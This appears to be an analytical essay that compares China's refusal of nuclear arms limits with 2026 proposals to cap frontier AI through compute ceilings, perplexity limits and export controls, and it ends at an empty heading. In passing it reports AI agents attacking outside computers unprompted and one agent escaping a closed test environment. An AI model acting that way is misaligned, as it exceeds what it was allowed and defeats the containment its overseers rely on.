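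China's demand on missile defence is at least specific, and an American government could meet it in whole or in part. But the Chinese government does not say it would accept a cap in return. It says only that all nuclear powers should join disarmament talks "when conditions are ripe", and it leaves itself to judge when they are.

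## Does weakness explain the refusal, or do other reasons explain it better?

The Chinese government has never said what would make conditions ripe for disarmament talks, so outsiders have to infer it from the reasons for its past refusals, which they dispute. Some think limits would have fixed China in an inferior position, and others that China has a different idea of what arms control is for. Inspection may have been too risky for a small force. China may want the United States to accept it politically before the two discuss weapons. Its restraint may also have been temporary, and its arguments a cover for a build-up it meant to carry out once it could.

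All five explanations fit most of the record up to 2019, because throughout those years China was weak, secretive, fond of declarations and unsure of American intentions. They lead to different predictions about what China will do as it grows stronger.

### Weakness

Weakness is the simplest explanation, and the closest to what Huang Hua told the United Nations in 1982. A state that is behind and expects to grow has little reason to sign a limit that holds it where it is. Britain and France, which also have a few hundred warheads each, have never joined a reduction agreement either. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The Soviet Union accepted its first limits on missiles in 1972, after it had caught up with the United States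 in launchers. If China is similar, it should become more willing to accept limits as the gap closes.

But having fewer weapons is different from being less able to retaliate. Hui Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese-language sources to argue that China has always sized its force against whichever country its leaders considered the main enemy. In 1965, facing both superpowers, China planned to develop four types of missile in eight years, for targets from American bases in South Korea to Moscow and the continental United States. After the border clashes of 1969, the Soviet Union became the main enemy, and China rushed the warhead for its DF-3 missile into production before the proof test.

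By Zhang's account, China stopped building in the 1980s once it could hit Soviet cities in retaliation. The Soviet Union then had more than 170 warheads for each Chinese one, so Chinese leaders evidently accepted that ratio. Their force could do very little to the United States, but the United States was then almost an ally. After 2011 they began to see it as the main adversary, and they decided the size of a new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. Zhang thinks they worried most about whether their nuclear force could survive an attack, and that the size of the build-up will depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce weapons (those able to destroy nuclear forces) that Washington builds.

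If Zhang is right, China's refusal should soften when its leaders trust their ability to retaliate, even if the United States still has several times as many warheads. It could harden even as China's arsenal grows if American interceptors increase faster than Chinese missiles. This version of the weakness explanation fits the 1980s much better than one based on numbers alone, but it is harder to test because no Chinese leader has said how much retaliation is enough.

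### A different idea of arms control

In a 2019 University of Maryland chapter, Gallagher argues that China is not simply waiting to catch up. She says it values broad declarations of intent, rules of behaviour and self-restraint, while the United States prefers numerical limits, detailed verification and openness about forces. In her view, progress came when Chinese leaders believed other nuclear powers were moving towards their ideas, and stopped when those hopes failed.

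Gallagher traces the difference to how each country thinks about security. Li Bin of Tsinghua University argues that Americans look for threats, meaning adversaries they must deter, while Chinese officials look for "challenges", meaning weaknesses of their own that someone might exploit. Falling behind in a technology is one such weakness, so China pursues some military projects to avoid surprise and to gain a place in intergovernmental talks on rules for the technology. Chinese planners also give military power less priority over economic and political power than American planners do. As evidence, Gallagher cites military spending, which stayed at about 2 per cent of a fast-growing economy for three decades.

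The two approaches conflicted in the 1990s, when the American and Chinese armed forces began regular exchanges. American officers gave detailed briefings, offered visits to sensitive sites and expected the same in return. They thought trust would come from working together on particular problems. The Chinese wanted to agree on the general principles of a peaceful relationship first, and saw the American requests partly as attempts to gather intelligence. China published its first white papers on security and defence and let senior American officers into installations that no American had visited before, but the Americans considered this minimal.

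Gallagher's account implies that greater strength would not change China's attitude to numerical limits, but that an American no-first-use pledge might. Her best evidence is that China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed the test ban treaty in the 1990s, when it was still far behind the United States and Russia. But those two countries were cutting their arsenals at the time, which narrowed the gap, so the same evidence also fits the weakness explanation.

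The build-up is a bigger problem for Gallagher's account. In 2019 she cited China's small arsenal as a sign of self-restraint and wrote that it had "not (yet)" undertaken a major build-up. Work on the new silo fields began in March 2020. She had qualified her argument by noting that Chinese experts saw little risk of nuclear attack as long as they were confident that the United States could not neutralise their retaliation. But if restraint lasted only as long as that confidence did, China was calculating its vulnerability much as any other nuclear power would. Gallagher calls the choice between national interest and strategic culture a false dichotomy. Her account explains why China keeps proposing promises and principles better than it explains why China rejects numerical limits.

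### Secrecy

A country whose small nuclear force depends on hiding puts that force at risk if it shows inspectors where the weapons are. In the exchanges of the 1990s, Chinese officials considered it too dangerous, and too embarrassing, for a much weaker country to reveal as much as the Americans did. According to Gallagher, Chinese experts agree that verification is an integral part of a treaty, but they may refuse to disclose the same information outside one.

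If secrecy is the main obstacle to arms limits, it should matter less as China's force grows, because a larger force can survive even if an enemy knows where it is. China should also be more willing to limit weapons that outsiders can already count. The new silo fields are a good test of both predictions. They contain 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, about three kilometres apart in open desert, where foreign researchers found them on commercial satellite images. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 475 launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States. About two-thirds of these are now at publicly known sites, although China can still hide which silos are full.

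Yet the government has not become more open. It has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017. When researchers revealed the silos in 2021, state media dismissed them as windmills, and officials later denied that China was significantly expanding its nuclear forces. Secrecy is a good reason for China to reject a treaty with inspections, like START I, but it does not explain why China refuses even to talk about numbers, since talks need no inspectors. Before President Trump met Xi in May 2026, China had said that it would not discuss the growth of its arsenal, according to Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026).

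### Politics first

Tong Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, reports that Chinese officials have said more and more clearly that China and the United States should stabilise their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues. Part of the difficulty is that Chinese political leaders use "strategic stability" to mean the stability of the whole relationship, while American experts, and many Chinese ones, use it to mean that neither side can disarm the other and neither is tempted to strike first. For Chinese leaders, a stable relationship requires the United States to accept the legitimacy of China's political system, coexist peacefully with it and respect what they call China's core interests.

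Zhao also finds that Chinese leaders expect nuclear weapons to help win this acceptance. Military writings describe strategic weapons as a way to shape China's surroundings and, under certain conditions, to achieve political goals directly. As early as 1964, Mao complained that the imperialists looked down on China because it had only grenades. Deng thought in 1988 that China would not have been a major power with significant influence without its atomic and hydrogen bombs and its satellites. His successors Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao wanted a missile force that matched China's standing, and in 2016 Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of the country's great-power status. In Zhao's account, Xi differed from his predecessors in that he expected a long confrontation with the United States, lifted their restraints on the armed forces and relied less on the established nuclear experts.

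Zhao gives four reasons to doubt that American weapons are the main cause of the build-up:

- China did not greatly expand its force after President Reagan announced a missile defence programme in 1983, or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. American capabilities have since improved only gradually.
- Silos are an expensive answer to missile defence. Decoys, manoeuvring missiles and launches from unexpected directions would cost less.
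- Senior Chinese experts, including military ones, were still arguing that the deterrent was largely credible shortly before the silos came to light. Many still do not understand the military case for so many.
- If American weapons were the cause, the government had every reason to say so and to put pressure on Washington. Instead it kept quiet and then denied the expansion.

Zhang's history answers the first point. In 1983 the United States was almost an ally, and in 2002 it was not yet the main adversary, so similar American programmes worried Chinese leaders less than they would later. On the second point, Zhao himself grants that large numbers of silos may help prevent a disarming strike, the danger Zhang stresses. The last two points are harder to answer, though Zhao relies partly on private conversations that nobody else can check. The two scholars' views are also closer than they first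 appear, because the choice of a main adversary is a political judgement, and once Chinese leaders had made it, American weapons that had existed for years became a reason to build.

If politics matters most, China's willingness to talk should depend on its relations with Washington, regardless of the ratio of warheads. Events in 2023 and 2024 fit this explanation. American and Chinese officials held one meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Nothing about inspection or the balance of forces had changed enough in those few months to explain the decision. Taiwan may have been only an excuse, which is hard to rule out from one case.

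A later paper, *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026), argues that the Chinese and American governments each consider the other's nuclear strategy more aggressive. Chinese analysts judge a strategy by whether it uses nuclear weapons against non-nuclear threats and whether it aims to win a nuclear war. They think American strategy does both. American strategists deny wanting to fight a nuclear war, but they expect China to threaten escalation if it is losing a conventional war, as they think any nuclear power would. Each side therefore treats the other's build-up as proof of bad intentions and its own as a response. Zhao thinks arms control agreements are unlikely in the near future.

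### Cover

The harshest explanation comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, which favours stronger American nuclear forces. *Nuclear Posture and Nuclear Posturing* (2024), by Christopher Ford, a former assistant secretary of state, divides Chinese policy into Mao's revolutionary years, a cautious period under Deng and his successors, and the present expansion. Ford does not deny that China was restrained in the middle period, but he thinks Deng restrained it so that Western countries would keep supplying the technology and trade China needed to grow. Deng's advice to "bide your time and hide your capabilities" implied that one day China would no longer need to hide them.

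On this reading, no first use was mostly a moral display that let China present itself to developing countries as the virtuous nuclear power. Ford also argues that such promises are worthless where they matter. A government can rely on a promise from a friend, whose weapons hardly worry it, but would not bet its security on an enemy accepting defeat rather than breaking its promise. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired Chinese general, had written that the slow growth of China's forces proved its pledge was sincere. Ford replies that the pledge now fails that test because the growth is no longer slow.

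Ford argues that the build-up came when China had less to fear than before. The American stockpile had fallen by 83 per cent since 1989, and China's conventional forces had grown far stronger. The United States began deploying its homeland interceptors in 2004 and still had only 44. If China wanted only a secure means of retaliation, he suggests, it could have put longer-range missiles on submarines in protected waters near its coast. He suspects that it wants an "offensive nuclear umbrella", under which it would attack Taiwan with conventional forces and use the threat of its nuclear weapons to deter the United States from intervening.

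Parts of Ford's case are weaker than they look. The American cuts left more than enough warheads to target every Chinese missile. Zhang counts the submarine force among the real limits on China's build-up, so submarines were not an easy substitute for land-based missiles. China's halt in plutonium production in the 1980s is also hard to reconcile with a plan to race to parity. Kristensen and colleagues report that China's existing stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium could support perhaps 1,000 warheads by about 2030, but that another 1,000 by 2035 would require new production. If China restarts that production on a large scale, Ford's case will be stronger.

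*Raising the minimum* (2022) describes almost the same umbrella as Ford does, though its politics are very different. It was published by Defense Priorities, a research group that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, and it traces the build-up to Beijing's wish to keep the option of taking Taiwan. In its account, Chinese leaders feared that American planners considered the threat of a nuclear first strike useful in defending the island, and wanted a deterrent large enough to impress even Washington's hawks. Defense Priorities regards this as insurance against coercion, while Ford regards it as preparation for aggression. The same missiles would serve either purpose, and in either case China would reject a limit that left American leaders believing their nuclear superiority was useful in a war over Taiwan.

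Ford predicts that China's arsenal will grow rapidly to parity and perhaps beyond, and that its leaders will become increasingly interested in nuclear coercion. He acknowledges that China's secrecy rules out complete confidence in any interpretation. Another weakness of the theory that China is biding its time is that both restraint and expansion count as signs of ambition. Only a limit that China accepted while it was still free to grow, and that required a real sacrifice, could count against the theory. The 1996 test ban comes close to meeting both conditions.

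### What each explanation predicts

The table separates the two versions of weakness, because they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What China should do as its arsenal grows | What else could change its position |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness in numbers | Soften, and accept a cap when it is close to the American level | Deep American cuts |
| Weakness in survivability | Soften once it trusts its ability to retaliate, even at a lower number | Limits on American missile defences and counterforce weapons |
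| A different idea of arms control | Keep preferring promises and rules to numbers | An American no-first-use pledge |
| Secrecy | Accept more inspection, since a larger force can survive it | Ways of checking that do not reveal where missiles are |
| Politics first | Refuse while relations are bad, and expect Washington to give way | American acceptance of China's political system and core interests |
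| Cover | Keep building and refusing, at least until parity | Little that the United States would be likely to offer |

### The build-up and the end of New START

China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, by Zhang's count, and the ratio of American to Chinese warheads has roughly halved. If China refused talks because it had fewer warheads, one might expect its position to have softened at least slightly, but it hardly did until the autumn of 2026. Its condition for joining talks only became vaguer, and in May it still refused to discuss numbers. Meanwhile, it has become more active in arms control on its own terms. Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* describes the 2025 white paper as more assertive, combining no first use and a preference for United Nations forums with proposals on new technologies. Gallagher's thesis fits this better than the idea that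 China was only waiting to catch up.

But the test is far from complete. China's 620 warheads are still far fewer than the 3,700 in the American military stockpile, or the more than 5,000 the United States has if retired warheads awaiting dismantlement are included. If the Pentagon is right that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and the American stockpile does not change, the United States will still have nearly four times as many as China, and the Soviet Union did not accept limits either when it was that far behind.

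People also disagree about what parity would mean. Ford compares an older projection of 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035 with New START's limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and concludes that China is sprinting towards parity. Kristensen and colleagues point out that 1,500 warheads is less than half of the whole American stockpile. Schneider quotes a forecast of parity within four or five years, which would require a sharp acceleration if it refers to whole stockpiles. The recent slowdown in Chinese production is slight evidence against Ford's claim of rapid growth.

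New START expired in February 2026. Hui Zhang (2026) points out in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* that no treaty limits the largest arsenals for the first time in half a century. According to Perry World House, the obstacles to an extension included Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern that the growth of China's arsenal had left the United States with too few weapons. China's refusal to accept limits has therefore helped to end the limits on its rivals, even though China had benefited from those limits and gave up nothing for them.

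The weakness explanation is also harder to test because the United States may respond to China's growth. If it puts more warheads on its missiles and builds Golden Dome, the gap may stop closing, and China could remain too weak to accept a limit however much it built. A government worried only about its relative position would have a strong reason to offer something now in return for a new cap on American forces, before they expand. China made no such offer in public for most of 2026.

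### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Xi hosted Trump and Russian president Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen for the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. Their joint declaration repeated the 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", but set no limits or timetable and did not mention negotiations on a reduction treaty, which Trump has wanted since his first term. Putin told journalists that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

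A promise to talk about risks is the kind of measure Gallagher would expect China to sign. The timing also fits Zhao's explanation, since the declaration came when Trump was on unusually good terms with Xi. Ford's supporters can correctly say that China has given up nothing so far. Still, the Chinese government had rejected common risk-reduction measures in its white paper only a year earlier, so agreeing to a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks is a small change in its position.

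The Arms Control Association reports two other details that may matter more than the declaration. In remarks that Xinhua released before the meeting, Xi called for the eventual prohibition and destruction of all nuclear weapons, but did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. And Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asks China to stop building, it answers, "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" Trump called this a hard thing to do.

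If Trump's account is accurate, China would accept limits if the United States cut 2,000 warheads. That is 54 per cent of the American stockpile, close to the half that Huang Hua asked for in 1982. It would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, nearly three times China's 620. A government that refused limits because it insisted on equal numbers, or whose restraint was only a cover for reaching parity, would not make that offer. But the evidence is one remark by a president who often speaks loosely, and China has not confirmed it. Chinese officials may also have named a figure because they were sure Trump would refuse it, much as Fu Cong did in 2020. The omission of the old condition from a short set of remarks is weaker evidence still, and Chinese diplomats could restore it at the next meeting.

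### The terms that Chinese scholars propose

Writers who present the Chinese case now ask mainly for changes in what the United States says and intends. *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a Chinese perspective published in July in the American journal Arms Control Today, argues that Washington criticises China for avoiding dialogue but has never taken Chinese concerns seriously. The day before the Shenzhen summit, Zhang wrote that the three leaders should agree on principles first and direct their experts to begin negotiating. He argued that a one-day meeting could not settle warhead numbers, but that without restraint the three countries were heading for an arms race none of them wanted.

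The principle that comes up most often is mutual vulnerability, which China has for decades wanted the United States to acknowledge. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, an American proposal, is sympathetic to this request and would add serious talks on a no-first-use treaty. Failing that, the United States could declare that its nuclear weapons exist solely to deter nuclear attack. The proposal also treats a more stable and respectful relationship as a necessary foundation for arms control.

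None of these terms requires equal numbers, further evidence that a shortage of warheads alone does not explain the refusal. They fit a government that worries about its ability to retaliate and wants the United States to recognise that ability. An American president could meet the first term with a single statement. If China still refused to discuss any limit after that, the case for Ford's explanation would be much stronger, but if it began to discuss numbers while it still had far fewer warheads, his explanation would be doubtful.

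American governments have hesitated to acknowledge vulnerability to China partly because they cannot tell what they would get in return. Doing so could alarm allies such as Japan, which depend on American nuclear protection and might think it weaker. A later president could also withdraw the acknowledgement. Zhao advises Washington to make its nuclear policy less ambiguous, and Beijing to clarify its concerns, recognise those of its rivals, and study how it wants to be reassured.

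## How would different limits on AI affect the country that is behind?

In 2026 the United States had about six nuclear warheads for every Chinese one. Its advantage in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, was larger, at about nine to one. Yet the best Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones by only a few months. An AI capability cap is an agreed limit on how capable AI systems may become, set directly or through the compute used to train them. Because China was much further behind in compute than in model capability, a cap could leave it almost level with the United States or far behind, depending on what the cap restricts.

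### How far behind is China?

In the autumn of 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 3 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The state-run newspaper also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who thinks China was two to three years behind before the Chinese company DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind.

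The percentages are hard to interpret. Stanford University's AI Index reported a gap of only 2.7 per cent in March, two months before Bloomberg Intelligence reported 9 per cent, so they were evidently measuring different things. A small difference in test scores can also mean a long delay if the last few points are the hardest to gain.

Estimates in months vary as well. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Export controls are American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one.

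Companies' claims about their own models are not reliable either. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it considered comparable to the best available American models. In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire called it probably the most capable Chinese model, but cited a joint American and British government assessment as evidence against parity. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese telecommunications research academy, considers Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools. Most of these views are consistent with a lag of two to nine months.

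Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, and thinks it matters more than a lead of a few months in research. He argues that as AI improves, a country with more compute can do research faster by running more AI researchers and experiments at once, and can use more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. The quality of the equipment matters too. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has said American restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same results. Chinese labs may have become more efficient since he said this.

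The United States both loosened and tightened its limits on AI chips in 2026. In January it began to review sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the American frontier, case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). By November it had imposed new curbs on AI chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). After Washington approved limited H200 sales, Beijing itself discouraged Chinese labs from buying the chips so that they would use Chinese ones, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security. Lawfare considers this the clearest sign that China is not in an all-out sprint for the most capable AI. A government might also do this if it expected a long race and did not want to depend on its rival for chips.

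### The proposals of autumn 2026

The main proposals to slow down came from American AI companies. On 28 July 2026, leading figures at all the major developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab knew how to monitor AI and align it (make it reliably do what its developers intend) well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" responsibly (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

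On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has begun to help build its own successors, so its abilities could grow faster than people's understanding of it. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, had attacked outside computers without being told to. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

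He proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), xAI (Elon Musk) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) had publicly agreed by that evening. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had disagreed two days earlier.

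AI development could be slowed in several ways. A pause would stop companies from training more capable models for a time. A pause that held every company at its present level would be a freeze. If it prohibited only work beyond the most advanced existing models, Chinese companies could continue until they reached the American level. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposes laws that would set "speed limits" on AI's improvement of itself. Anthropic has concluded that a meaningful pause would need the agreement of several well-resourced labs in several countries, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as an extremely complex form of arms control.

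A compute threshold would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. A cruder version would limit data centre construction instead. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres they may add. It argues that self-improving AI needs so much new capacity that even a rough limit would delay it significantly.

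The third approach is to limit what models can do, however much compute went into them. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki proposed such limits in late November. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, followed with *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

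### Can anyone measure capability well enough to cap it?

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Let p be the probability it gave to the piece that came next. The model's loss is the average of −ln p over the text, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

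Labs keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, so a compute threshold captures only part of their progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment that perplexity is therefore a much better guide than compute alone. But perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It doesn't measure the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as its developers want.

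On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, labs could easily manipulate it, and a limit based on it would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning.

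Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a perplexity cap would miss. He studied 19 open models, whose files anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a line that predicts a model's score on a general index of ability from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if a cap pushed labs to put all their effort into other methods. He also gives an absurd example of how the measure could be manipulated. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some correct answers zero probability, yet it could be as capable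 as its makers liked.

Under a perplexity cap, Chinese labs could catch up in pretraining, but American labs could use their extra chips to stay ahead in reinforcement learning, which also takes a great deal of compute.

### A worked example

Suppose the leader's largest training run uses 10 units of compute and the follower's uses 3. The table applies four limits to these invented numbers: a freeze and a common ceiling, both used in the nuclear example, plus export controls and a speed limit.

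| Arrangement | Leader's largest run | Follower's largest run | Follower's run as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Common ceiling of 10, follower can buy chips | 10 | Up to 10 | Up to 100% |
| Common ceiling of 10, export controls hold follower at 3 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Speed limit that lets each side double | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| No limit, leader triples, export controls hold follower at 3 | 30 | 3 | 10% |

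A common ceiling lets the country that is behind catch up only if it can get the chips. If export controls keep it at 3, the common ceiling has the same effect as a freeze. In the nuclear example, the weaker side could always build up to the ceiling because it did not depend on its rival for missiles.

A limit on the speed of growth is no better for the country that is behind. If both sides double, as the limit allows, the ratio between them stays the same but the gap grows from 7 units to 14.

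The follower's complaint is weaker in the case shown in the last row. If the leader would otherwise triple its largest run, a ceiling combined with export controls leaves the follower with 30 per cent of the leader's compute, instead of the 10 per cent it would have without an agreement. A follower that expects to fall further behind could reasonably accept such a ceiling. One that expects to make its own advanced chips soon has less reason to accept it, unless the agreement lets it use those chips to build up to the ceiling.

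Export controls also limit a country's total number of chips rather than the size of its largest training run. Suppose that, in line with Parrack's ratio, the leader has 90 units of compute and the follower has 10. The follower could match a run of 10 units by pooling every chip it owns. Parrack considers whether China could pool its compute in this way while the United States could not. But the follower would have nothing left for experiments or for running its existing models, while the leader would have 80 units to spare. A ceiling on single training runs therefore leaves most of the leader's advantage in place.

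A limit on new data centres could reduce that advantage if it let each country add the same amount. If the leader had 90 units and the follower had 10, adding 10 units each would reduce the ratio from 9:1 to 5:1. The ratio would fall by less if the agreement counted gigawatts and the follower's chips did less work for the same electricity.

### Slowing down while keeping the chip controls

In his September essay, Amodei called for slowing AI development while keeping controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and said that pacing AI development worldwide would require China's cooperation (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). He wrote that slowing down could give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the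 United States' lead in AI". In November he again called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, whom Castillo and Chan quote, asked what would happen if the United States wanted China's cooperation on safety while restricting its compute: "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" In the worked example, it looks like the third row of the table, where China would promise not to exceed a level that the United States was already trying to stop it from reaching. The Chinese government objected within two days.

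Amodei's reasoning makes more sense from the leader's side. His second step would limit only companies in democracies. If those companies held their largest runs at 10 and China could buy as many chips as it liked, China could exceed that limit without breaking any promise. Export controls guard against this, and may make a slowdown acceptable in Washington. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" when he played down the calls to intervene.

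Anthropic had made a similar argument in a post about two scenarios for 2028. In the better one, the United States tightens export controls and keeps its advantage in compute, and Anthropic thinks that successful safety talks with China are most likely in that case. The argument depends on China being more willing to negotiate from a weaker position. China might instead conclude that the talks were part of the effort to keep it weak. It could point to testimony to the US Senate in June, in which Feith (2026) described export controls as important for preserving American technological, economic and national-security advantages.

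The United States could offer to relax the controls as part of an agreement, letting China buy enough chips to reach the ceiling but not exceed it. This would change the case in the third row of the table into the case in the second. But the United States would give up the lead in training that Amodei wants to protect, and China would still have the chips if the agreement collapsed.

Altman and Brockman's evolving limits create a different problem for a follower. A capability threshold would in principle be the same for Chinese and American labs, but the leader would reach it first and could be the first to show that its safeguards were adequate. If the ceiling then rose from 10 to 20, a follower still at 3 would have to multiply the size of its largest run by nearly seven to reach it, instead of by a little over three.

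### Falling costs

AI gets cheaper much faster than missiles do. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls about 40-fold a year.

That estimate describes what it costs to use a model, which can fall faster than the compute needed to train one. Suppose, cautiously, that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. A follower held at 3 units could then match the leader's present model in about 13 months without more chips. If the compute needed fell to a tenth each year, it would take a little over six months. If the follower also needed four times as much compute for the same result, the higher of Liang's figures, it would take nearly two and a half years at the slower rate of decline and a little over one year at the faster rate.

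Better methods help the follower catch up only if the limit is on capability, because the leader then cannot advance while the follower approaches the cap. Under a compute cap of 10 units, better methods help the leader too. If they made compute three times as effective in a year, the leader's 10 units would do what 30 do now and the follower's 3 would do what 9 do now, so the follower would still have 30 per cent of the leader's effective compute. A country that cannot buy enough chips should therefore prefer a cap on capability to one on compute. A perplexity cap would fall between the two, because the leader could still improve its models in ways that don't lower perplexity.

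Governments might also lower a compute ceiling every year to hold capability constant. On the cautious assumption, a ceiling of 10 units would fall to 3.3 after one year and 1.1 after two. That is below the 3 units the follower already had, so both countries would be training at the same level even with export controls in place.

OpenAI expects something like this catching up to happen anyway. In a policy statement that also calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, it predicts that models from around the world will increasingly approach today's frontier and become widely available. This gives a leader that wants to stay ahead a reason to oppose a fixed limit on capability, since its lead would shrink while it waited at the limit.

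### Could the follower cheat or pull ahead?

Critics of a slowdown worry that it would help the country that is behind catch up. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with Trump's view that winning the race comes first. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) supports slowing down but argues that one country cannot do it successfully alone. OpenAI reported that after one of its agents escaped a closed test environment, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Even a lead of months could matter if AI is starting to improve itself, because whoever is ahead may then advance faster.

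How quickly China would catch up during an American slowdown depends on where its progress comes from. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China produces with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. In early September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless. If it is right, slowing American progress would slow Chinese progress too, since a model trained on another's output has less to learn once that other model stops improving. Distillation could bring China close to the American level but would be unlikely to take it far beyond. If Chinese progress is mostly homegrown, the United States faces a greater risk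 of being overtaken.

Parrack concludes that the United States has a large enough advantage in compute to slow down. He takes seriously the risks that export controls fail during a slowdown or that the United States loses its lead by accident. These risks are connected, since the controls protect the advantage his argument relies on.

Cheating is a separate danger from open competition. Suppose both countries agree to a ceiling of 10 units of compute and one secretly uses 15. The follower in the example has only 10 units in total, so it could not do this at first. But if the compute needed for training falls to a third each year, it could get the same result a year later with 5 units, half of its chips. A compute ceiling that stays at 10 would allow that run. Falling compute needs therefore help a follower under a capability cap, whether it complies or cheats.

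The follower also has reason to fear cheating. A leader with 90 units could immediately hide a 15-unit run in a sixth of its capacity. Amodo argues that technical means of checking AI development would let both countries slow down without trusting each other naively. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes could do part of this checking inside companies that admit them. But Amodei leaves cooperation with authoritarian governments to the third step of his plan, and he acknowledges that checking their compliance would be a serious challenge.

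## What have Chinese officials and scholars said about limiting AI?

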